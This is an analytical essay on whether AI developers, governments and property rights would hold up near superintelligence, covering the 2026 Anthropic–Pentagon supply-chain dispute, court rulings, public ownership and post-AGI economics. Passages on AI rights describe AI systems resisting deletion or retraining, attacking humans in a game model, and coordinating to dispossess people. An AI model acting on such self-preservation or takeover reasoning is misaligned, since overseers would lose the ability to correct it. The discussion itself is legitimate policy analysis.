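An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be worth little unless both governments could make their own AI companies comply. The US government can pressure a company in ways that range from refusing to buy its products to taking it over, and the law treats these very differently. In 2026 the Pentagon used some of the milder measures against Anthropic, and the courts are still deciding how far the law allowed it to go.

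### From customer to owner

The government can first put pressure on AI developers as their customer. It may choose its suppliers and reject terms it dislikes. It may also exclude a supplier as a security risk, which does more damage because other contractors must then stop using that supplier's products in their government work. Procurement laws set the grounds and procedures for such an exclusion, and the First Amendment forbids the government from using contracts to punish criticism.

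Licensing goes further, because a company needs permission before it acts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive technology abroad, and judges have little power to review its decisions. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the most powerful closed AI models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May. No federal statute requires a licence to train a model or use it inside the United States, so a president who wanted that power would need Congress to grant it. Even the federal testing of new models under a June 2026 executive order is voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

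The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before its other orders. An executive who wilfully refuses risks a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The president can also demand information, as Biden did in 2023 when he required developers to report their largest training runs. It is much less clear that the president can use the act to force a company to change what it sells. The act's regulations let a supplier turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale.

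To buy part of a company, the government usually needs the company's consent and money that Congress has approved. In August 2025 it bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants already meant for the company, and took no board seat. A special "golden share" can give the government much more power. It got one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel, and the president can now veto some plant closures. Ordinary Anthropic shares give their holders hardly any say in how the company is run, so the government would need a special share to have much influence. A company that depends on permits or federal contracts might find it hard to refuse.

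The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it seizes private property for public use, and a president normally needs a statute to seize it. A 1948 statute lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with physical goods in mind, so a court might not extend it to an AI model.

### Truman and the steel mills

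The Supreme Court set the main limit on seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. A labour law allowed Truman to ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days. The Defense Production Act also then let him requisition property, but his lawyers considered the procedure too slow. He relied on his own constitutional powers instead.

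The companies sued, and the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, 55 days after the seizure. He returned the mills at once, and the strike then went ahead and lasted more than seven weeks. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. A few years before the seizure, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

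*Youngstown* is good evidence that a president will obey a court in wartime, on a matter he thinks vital. The ruling would protect an AI company less well than it protected the steel companies, because Congress can authorise a seizure, and a president can claim that an existing statute already does. An order to return what was seized might not work either, because a government that had copied the company's model could return the buildings and keep the copy, which Truman could not do with a steel mill.

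### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them, but it would not let Claude carry out lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

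On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to do so. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that he was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential.

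Hegseth never carried out the second threat, so no court decided whether it was legal. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms of sale. The government could have answered that it wanted the same product under a different contract.

Anthropic refused in public on February 26. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Some agencies cut off Claude the same day. Hegseth made his formal findings only on March 3, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

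### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two similar-sounding statutes, which Anthropic challenged in different courts on March 9. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, extracting data or other manipulation |
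| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | March 26: suspended | April 8: left in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Struck down | In force; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

Lin's injunction of March 26 also suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, but it left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another company. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 didn't overturn the injunction, because it dealt only with the second designation. The judges let that designation stand temporarily without deciding whether it was legal, and sped up the case. They weighed Anthropic's likely financial losses against the harm of interfering with military AI during "an active military conflict".

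On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused a law aimed at hostile saboteurs. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach or change a model after delivering it, contrary to the Pentagon's claim that the company might disable Claude during an operation. Lin rejected one major claim by Anthropic, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, so her judgment limits presidents less than *Youngstown* did.

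On September 3 Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). This was technically true because the second designation was still in force. So although the statement sounded like open defiance of Lin, it doesn't by itself show that the Pentagon disobeyed her.

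Three weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

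### Who had the better argument

The Pentagon's supporters say that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit's majority similarly worried that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

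These are good reasons to change suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but weaker reasons to tell defence contractors to stop all business with the company. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that a contractor must now accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security. National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

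The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit thought the government acted because of the contract dispute, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations, reasoning that officials who were close to a deal couldn't have seriously feared sabotage. Michael's memo supports her view, since it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the higher risk.

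OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon was willing to accept similar limits from another company. The wording or enforcement may differ, though, and Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

### Resilience and fragility

People who expect order to hold can point out that both sides fought this dispute in court. Anthropic didn't sabotage anything or hide its models. Lin restrained the president within 27 days of his post, and the government appealed against the March injunction but didn't ask for an emergency order to lift it. Anthropic had feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but by September investors reportedly valued it at over $900 billion, and it went public two months later. Officials also kept working with the company on its Mythos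 model, which Anthropic offered for defending critical software.

Pessimists can also find plenty of evidence in this case. Federal agencies obeyed a social media post before anyone had made a legal finding. Hegseth announced a ban on business that went well beyond what the statute allowed. Trade associations told Lin that their members now feared similar treatment, so some companies may give in without a public fight. The executive also sometimes disobeys judges. Lawfare, the legal site that published Morse's analysis, tracks government non-compliance in habeas corpus cases, in which people challenge their detention.

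The D.C. Circuit's deference is probably the most worrying sign for the final months before superintelligence. The court deferred partly because the country was at war, and a government that believed a rival was about to overtake it could claim an emergency almost every day. One of the supply-chain laws also has a clause that appears to bar judges from reviewing a decision if the government restricts what it discloses. According to a Lawfare article, Anthropic had several ways around the clause, but a more secretive government might rely on it.

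The stakes in 2026 were still fairly low because the Pentagon had other suppliers. If Claude had been the only system able to defeat a rival, banning it would have made no sense. Hegseth would have had far more reason to use the Defense Production Act, and the government would have been much less likely to leave Anthropic alone afterwards.

### Should the public own the AI companies?

Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" wanted to decide how the military fights. Supporters of public ownership similarly object that a few executives could build superintelligence without asking anyone. A single public project could also stop companies from racing each other, protect its models from foreign spies and share the profits with everybody. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could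 handle superintelligence.

Opponents of a single government project can cite the same dispute. Anthropic could refuse two uses because it was a private company with its own lawyers and other customers. The head of a government laboratory who refused could be fired immediately, and the public might never learn why. A single project would also raise the risk of the coups Forethought describes, and China might see it as the start of a sprint. Skilled researchers could resign in protest, though this matters less as AI takes over their work.

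A minority stake would avoid some of these problems. If the government held nonvoting shares, citizens would gain from AI's profits while the president gained little new power. But the government would profit from the companies it regulates, and might hesitate to order a pause that lowered their value. Whether public ownership makes superintelligence more accountable depends mostly on whether courts and legislators can overrule the officials in charge. If they can, they could also control private developers through ordinary law, but if they can't, public ownership makes the danger worse.

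The Trump administration chose a much lighter approach. On September 29, four days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary, and ignoring it would not break the law.

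The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company falsely told customers or investors that it was complying, regulators or shareholders could sue it for deception. The accord might also get auditors into the companies before a crisis. But it doesn't limit the president or require any company to stop training a model that its auditor considers dangerous.

### Why a developer might obey, or not

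A company close to superintelligence would still depend on things a state can control, such as electricity and cooling for its data centres, and its executives could still go to prison. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which have other businesses to protect and would probably cut off a customer if a judge ordered it. Developers also need the state's help against foreign spies and saboteurs. Their employees may refuse to take part in a crime, or report it.

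These pressures weaken if the company expects to finish soon. Suppose obeying an order to stop is worth 30 to a developer, finishing first is worth 100, and getting caught costs it 20. If the developer has a probability *p* of finishing before anyone can stop it, defiance is worth

100*p* − 20(1 − *p*)

This is better than obeying when *p* is above about 42%. Doubling the penalty for getting caught, to 40, raises the threshold only to 50%. Faster detection could have a much larger effect. If inspectors inside the company cut *p* from 60% to 30%, obeying would be better at either penalty. The figures are invented, but real penalties are small beside the prize. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

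Executives might defy a government for reasons they consider noble, such as a belief that the government would use superintelligence to crush its opponents, or that stopping would let a more careless rival win. Some would be sincere, and a few might be right. But if a company keeps control of superintelligence because it distrusts the government, voters and judges can no longer hold that company accountable.

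Obeying the state isn't always lawful. A president could tell a developer to spy on judges or help him ignore an election, and the company would have to refuse in order to stay within the law. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic turned down a powerful customer, offered an orderly handover and went to court, which is encouraging. But the dispute doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a valid order to hand over its best model or stop training. Such an order would threaten its whole plan, whereas the Pentagon's contract was a small part of its business.

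The most likely outcome may be a quiet compromise between the government and an AI company, since the government needs the company's engineers and can offer protection and electricity in return. The company could keep building while officials get early access and overlook its legal problems. Neither side would be defying the other, and people with a reason to sue might never find out.

### What a court could do in time

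A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side, and can punish disobedience with prison or rising fines. In 2023 a judge fined Twitter $350,000 for complying with a search warrant three days late. The fine started at $50,000 for the first day and doubled each day after that. On the same terms, a company that held out for 25 days would owe about $1.7 trillion, more than Anthropic's value in late November. A court order can also bind anyone who knowingly helps a company break it, which could include the owner of its data centres.

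But someone with the right to sue has to bring the case and show that the company is breaking a law. A secret sprint would leave outsiders with little evidence, and in late 2026 a developer could attempt one without violating any federal statute on AI. Contempt of court is also a much weaker threat to a president than to a company, because the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department.

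The Anthropic case shows how long courts can take. Judge Lin suspended the government's actions 17 days after the lawsuit was filed and reached a judgment after 171 days, while the D.C. Circuit took 200. If AI research were moving ten times as fast as before, those periods would be equivalent to roughly six months, five years and five and a half years of progress at the old pace. Only the 17-day order would come while the technology was still roughly what the parties had described. An early order can keep things as they are while a court decides, but only if it arrives before the company finishes training or the government copies the model.

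Congress could make governments and AI developers more likely to stay within the law by settling the hard legal questions in advance. It could define what a developer may not do without permission, give independent evaluators the right to go straight to a judge, and assign the cases to a court that can handle secret evidence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, already hears classified requests for surveillance. A similar court for AI would need power over officials as well as companies. It could then rule within days on the seizure of an AI developer or a rush to build superintelligence, but the ruling would work only if marshals, data-centre operators and the president obeyed it.

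## Whether owners would keep what they own

A court order protects an owner only while someone with power is willing to enforce it. An Anthropic shareholder who expects her shares to replace her wages depends on that enforcement more than most owners do today.

### Why capital might matter more than it does now

Money often fails to buy results. Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the US War Department to build an aeroplane, which crashed into the Potomac in December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers, who had spent about $1,000, flew theirs. A rich person without expertise has trouble telling good engineers from bad ones, and the best engineers often prefer to work on their own projects. AI that could do all human work would remove most of this difficulty. Anyone who could pay for the chips could run copies of the best AI researcher, and the copies wouldn't leave to start a rival firm.

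This is the main argument that capital, meaning data centres, factories and the money to buy them, will matter more after AGI. People who own little would lose ground because employers and governments would no longer need their work. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse".

Critics call it a poor plan for everyone to save as much as possible now, though that seems to follow from the argument so far. Savings are useless if superintelligence kills everybody, or if whoever controls it allocates goods by plan and ignores old claims. If neither happens, society may be so rich that people without savings live well and extra money adds little. Defenders of saving answer that some wants are hard to satisfy, and that people might pay for longer lives, for scarce things such as flats in central Manhattan, or for causes they believe in. But the world's wealth is about $500 trillion, so someone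 with $1 million owns two billionths of it and would have very little influence over any large cause.

Both sides could be right, since capital as a whole could become far more powerful while small savers gain almost nothing from it. The case for saving also depends on today's ownership claims still being honored.

### What the economic models leave out

Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI shows why ownership would matter so much. It divides work into bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, and supplementary work, which isn't needed for growth. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of the supplementary work. Output then grows in proportion to computing power.

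Suppose one unit of computing power could reproduce everything people do at work. In a simplified version of the model, wages make up half of all income when the economy has one unit, 10% when it has nine, and 1% when it has 99. Labour's share shrinks only because the income from computing power grows, so wages needn't fall. The model assumes the owners of the computing power receive that income, but doesn't explain why a government, an army or the AI itself would let them.

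One critic of post-AGI economics complained in February 2026 that economists change the parameters of their models but keep the structure. In their models, computing gets cheaper and growth speeds up, but people remain the only consumers and property stays safe. A property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company. It has force because the state can monitor what happens, has a monopoly on violence and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. Advanced AI could change all of this. AI systems might also own capital and spend money on their own goals, which would blur the line between capital and labour.

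The critic calculates that if a forecast depends on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, it holds in only 0.6% of cases (0.6 multiplied by itself ten times). That figure is too low if the assumptions tend to be right or wrong together, and some results hold even when an assumption is wrong. Restrepo's result on labour's share, for example, would hold even if a general seized every data centre, because labour would still earn almost nothing relative to the total. But the model gives savers no reason to think that today's owners would be the ones who get rich.

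### Why AI systems might respect property

Someone strong enough to seize the computing power might refrain because other people would fear being next. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, makes this argument in *The case for AI property rights*, using Alaska as an example. The state has about $1 trillion of property, excluding what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and could win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder whose property was safe, and would stop working and investing.

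He expects AI systems that owned property to reason the same way. He would therefore let AI systems with lasting goals earn wages, make contracts and own things. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, and it might get more of them that way than through a risky revolt. People would be safe even if their labour was worthless, because robbing them would frighten every other owner.

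His main evidence is Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned grain and tried to do away with money. He told Filan in episode 48 of the AI safety podcast AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Civil war caused some of that collapse, but Lenin did restore private trade in 1921. Still, the damage from expropriation deters people only if they foresee it, and the Bolsheviks had already carried out the seizures because they expected to get rich from them.

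Filan also objected that AI systems could choose to take property only from those who produce nothing, so productive systems would have no reason to worry. Assadi replied that any AI may become obsolete as newer ones appear, so it would want to protect owners who no longer work. Filan answered that it may be much easier to upgrade an AI than a person, in which case an AI might never expect to become obsolete as people had.

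Governments have sometimes limited a seizure as Filan describes. During the First World War the United States seized German-owned businesses, and in December 1918 it sold Bayer's American company for $5.3 million. American investors had little reason to think they were next, because the law applied only to enemy nationals. A legal distinction between people and AI could be just as clear.

Assadi accepts that his argument depends on how AI arrives. A single system that could defeat everyone by itself would not need to consider anyone else's fears. He reads colonial history as showing that conquerors took the most when a far stronger society suddenly met a much weaker one. British settlers in Tasmania took all the land and killed or removed nearly all the Aboriginal people, while some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. He thinks AI will join the economy gradually, and gives only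 a 5–10% chance that software improvements alone will set off an intelligence explosion. He wrote that before AI progress accelerated in 2026, and if he is wrong about the speed, owners would lose much of the protection he describes.

Assadi's proposal would also take income from the Anthropic shareholder, because Claude's wages would belong to Claude instead of Anthropic. He hopes companies would respond by training AI systems that want to repay the cost of creating them, which would give the companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. The shareholder's income would then depend on Claude's willingness to pay.

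### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AI systems to have private-law rights, but for a different reason. They consider an AI of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. Its owner can legally delete or retrain it, so it has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to stop it before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AI, in which an attack means trying to disempower the other side permanently. The table gives the human payoff first.

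| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Humans attack** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. A promise not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack the victim would have no court to enforce it. A right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, since AI systems could expect people to withdraw it when it became expensive.

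Courts can enforce small bargains, however. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent. For this to work, AI systems would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, which companies already have.

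The model leaves out discounting, and Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But discounting could also limit the total value of trade. If trading has a fixed chance of ending after each deal, the expected total is 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%. The chance might easily be that low if there were millions of small trades a day, but this would be much less likely if the AI expected to outgrow its need for people soon.

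Trust also remains a problem after AI gets contract rights, because each side should still attack if it expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should choose it only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17% sure. The first years would therefore be the most dangerous, because neither side would yet have much reason to count on future trade.

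Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails once human labour has no value to AI. They think that point may be far off, because a very capable AI might still hire people for jobs that aren't worth its time. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 to prepare her tax return, because doing it herself would take half an hour, in which she could earn $500. But an AI can copy itself, so its main limit would be chips or electricity rather than time. If electricity was scarce and people used a lot of it to stay alive, the AI would do better to take their power supply than to hire them.

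### Could AI systems leave people out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would cause human extinction, reply that AI systems could coordinate with one another and exclude humans. The systems might honor each other's contracts and property but not those of humans, much as people respect each other's land but not the territory a dog has marked.

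Assadi doubts that AI systems would coordinate so well, since private information and the commitment problem could divide them as they divide states. AI systems might build a shared enforcer to solve this, but one party could hide a flaw in it. Assadi is probably right that such problems won't disappear entirely, but AI systems may not need perfect coordination to rob people. Rivals who distrust each other on most matters have often agreed to divide a weaker party's property. For example, Prussia and Russia partitioned Poland three times, twice with Austria.

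An online exchange in 2026 about whether today's shareholders might one day own galaxies concerned the same problem. The sceptic who began it argued that property ultimately depends on force. A chief executive with a superintelligence that obeyed only him probably wouldn't step down just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. One defender of shareholders' prospects thought it more likely that developers would train AI to follow a written specification, and that employees, directors and officials would watch for changes to it. Changing it secretly would require many accomplices, the defender argued, and OpenAI's safety researchers have often left to found rivals when they disagreed with Altman. The defender added that the people in charge would mostly be rich already and would not want to abolish wealth.

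Another defender suggested that whoever controlled the AI would need a way to divide the gains, and the share register would be an obvious choice. The reply was that people who had just taken over the world would be more likely to divide it among themselves. This seems right, at least for small shareholders. Public investors in Anthropic have almost no say in what Claude's specification contains, and they wouldn't take part in deciding how to divide the gains.

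A third participant drew on the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on contests in which animals either fight or retreat. A rule under which owners fight and newcomers retreat can outcompete both constant fighting and constant retreat, so property may not need human laws. But that result applies to rivals of similar strength, when a fight would harm them more than the prize would benefit them. It wouldn't protect an owner whom a rival could push aside with little harm to itself.

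### What owners recovered after seizures

Revolutions and wars have produced many seizures, and owners' luck has varied enormously.

| Seizure | Main losers | What they got back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US takes enemy property, 1917–1918 | German companies and citizens | Most of the value, under a 1928 law, though Bayer recovered its American name only in 1994 |
| Russia cancels the tsar's debts, 1918 | Foreign bondholders, many of them French | $400 million for the French, agreed in 1996 |
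| Japan's land reform, 1947–1950 | Landlords | An official price that inflation had made almost worthless |
| Cuba nationalises foreign firms, 1960 | Nearly 6,000 American claimants | Nothing by 2025, on claims of $1.9 billion |
| Iran's revolution, 1979 | American companies and citizens | More than $2.5 billion, through a tribunal in The Hague |

Americans who lost property in Iran were well compensated because their government had frozen Iranian assets and could use them to bargain. It had much less to offer Cuba or withhold from it. If a foreign power or an American faction seized Anthropic during the interval, shareholders would need someone with similar leverage over whoever seized it. But a party that had superintelligence might not need anything that others could offer.

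Japan's landlords lost their land through legislation, and the country's Supreme Court upheld the price in 1953. They lost nearly everything even though they kept all their procedural rights. An American government could similarly take AI shareholders' shares at a price set before an intelligence explosion. The shareholders could argue that the Constitution requires just compensation, but courts might not count profits that depended on a technology nobody had yet built.

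Investors who spread their money across many countries survived these events. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton estimate that Russia made up about 6% of the world's stock market at the start of 1900, so someone who owned shares in every market could bear losing all their Russian shares in 1917. Spreading money this way protects investors less if one country or company comes to hold most of the world's valuable capital.

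### Landowners who kept their land

Owners can also keep their property while their share of national wealth shrinks. According to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), farmland made up nearly two thirds of Britain's national capital in the early 18th century, and it now makes up less than 2%. This happened without a revolution, because factories, railways and later many other kinds of business grew far faster, and newcomers owned much of the new wealth. Some landowners bought railway shares or had coal under their fields, but most couldn't know in advance which new industries would grow.

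A small loss of share at each stage of growth is enough to produce this decline. Suppose that each time an economy doubles in size, people who owned nothing before end up with 10% of it. After seven doublings, the economy is 128 times as large and the original owners' share has fallen to 48%, but they are still about 61 times as rich as when they started. During an AI boom, the newcomers could be start-ups the public can't invest in, or AI systems that own property.

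Many people would happily accept such a decline. But as British landowners lost relative wealth, they also became less able to protect what they still had. In 1911 the House of Lords, which they had long dominated, lost its veto over most legislation. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919, and many families had to sell land to pay it. Owners who become richer but lose influence may see the law change against them a few years later. This process took more than a century in Britain, but an intelligence explosion might leave owners only a few years to react.

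### What markets seem to expect

If investors thought their property was in danger, market prices should give some sign of it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, look for the effects of AI in long-term interest rates (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, that prices reflect what investors know). They use a standard relation, which in simplified form is

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

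Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's impatience, *h* is the yearly chance that a saver won't live to use the money, and *g* is the expected growth in consumption. *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth at 2% and *h* at 0, the interest rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year would raise it to 31%, because people who expect to be rich see less need to save. With growth still at 2%, a 10% yearly chance of death would raise it to 13%.

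Fear of expropriation should also raise interest rates, since savers won't lend at low rates if they expect to lose their money. Yet the US government could borrow for thirty years at less than 2% above inflation when Chow and colleagues published their argument in January 2023, and at less than 3% throughout 2025. Either most investors expected neither explosive growth nor disaster, or they hadn't considered those possibilities.

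Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means that investors either came to expect slower growth in consumption or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad. Neither fits with investors becoming convinced that superintelligence was coming. Another possible explanation, based on the capital argument, is that workers who expect AI to take their wages save more, which pushes interest rates down.

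Share prices are even harder to interpret. Ignoring interest, Anthropic's first-day value of about $2 trillion is consistent with certainty that the company will be worth that much, but also with a 10% chance of $20 trillion and a 90% chance of losing everything. A buyer who plans to sell next summer doesn't need a view on what superintelligence would do to shareholders. The fall in the price later that month doesn't show whether investors expected to keep what they own either, since they may just have expected lower profits.

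Investors can also miss a catastrophe until it is very close. The historian Niall Ferguson found that bond investors showed little alarm about a great European war until the last days of July 1914. The London and New York stock exchanges closed on July 31 and didn't reopen for share trading for more than four months. Shareholders still owned their shares but had lost the usual way to sell them.

### A hundredfold gain that may not be worth having

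Suppose the shareholder invests $1,000, and the investment grows to $100,000 by the time superintelligence arrives. She thinks there is only a 20% chance that anyone will honour her claim. The claim's expected value is therefore $20,000, which looks like an excellent return.

The calculation doesn't account for a dollar being more useful in some futures than in others. If everybody's investments have also grown a hundredfold, the price of a flat in Manhattan will probably have risen with them, while many ordinary goods may be almost free. She is also most likely to be paid in a world that is peaceful, lawful and very rich, where she may need the money least.

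We can roughly allow for this by assuming that her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending, so each doubling adds the same amount. Giving up $1,000 from a budget of $50,000 this year then lowers her satisfaction by 0.020 units. The table shows what she can expect in return if she spends the whole $100,000 in one later year. Amounts are in today's prices.

| What she could spend that year without the investment | Gain if she is paid | Expected gain at 20% |
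| --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| $940,000 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| $5 million | 0.020 | 0.004 |

If society shares its new wealth so widely that an investor could spend $5 million even without her investment, the investment returns only about a fifth of what it cost her. She breaks even if she could spend about $940,000 without it. If society shares nothing, investing is clearly worthwhile.

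So the $20,000 is a poor reason to save, but insurance may be a good one. The money would help most in a future where those in power honour small shareholders' claims but give little to people who own nothing. A 2% chance of that future would be enough to justify saving the $1,000, if she would otherwise have $50,000 to spend. It is hard to say whether the chance is even that high. A government or company that felt no duty to feed people without property might not pay small shareholders either, but Victorian Britain carefully protected investors while sending paupers to the workhouse.

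She may also need the $1,000 before superintelligence arrives. If she loses her job to AI two years earlier, or a crisis closes the stock exchange for a few months, cash for rent and food would be worth more to her than a claim she can't yet sell.

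## Whether the public would stay calm

If AI took millions of jobs within a year or two, many of the people who lost them would be angry at the same time, and some might riot. Public order could also break down if AI accidents and attacks kept interrupting electricity, banking or hospitals, or if people became frightened of superintelligence itself.

### Jobs in 2026

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026 from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that 178,000 people left the workforce. As baby boomers retire and the government restricts immigration, fewer people compete for work, so the rate can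 fall even when hiring stalls. For now, investment in AI has also increased hiring in factories and construction.

Young workers have done worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they fired more, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

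Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for similar damage in the government's household survey and didn't find it. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% in the summer of 2026, according to Ekonomim's *Yapay zeka işe alımları vurdu mu?*. That was higher than the year before, but within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% that TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives for earlier summers since 2022. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, which raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant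 jump in 2026.

Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is missing from the count of young programmers, but she isn't unemployed. She may be bitterly disappointed, but she can probably pay some rent, and people who still have an income have more to lose by rioting.

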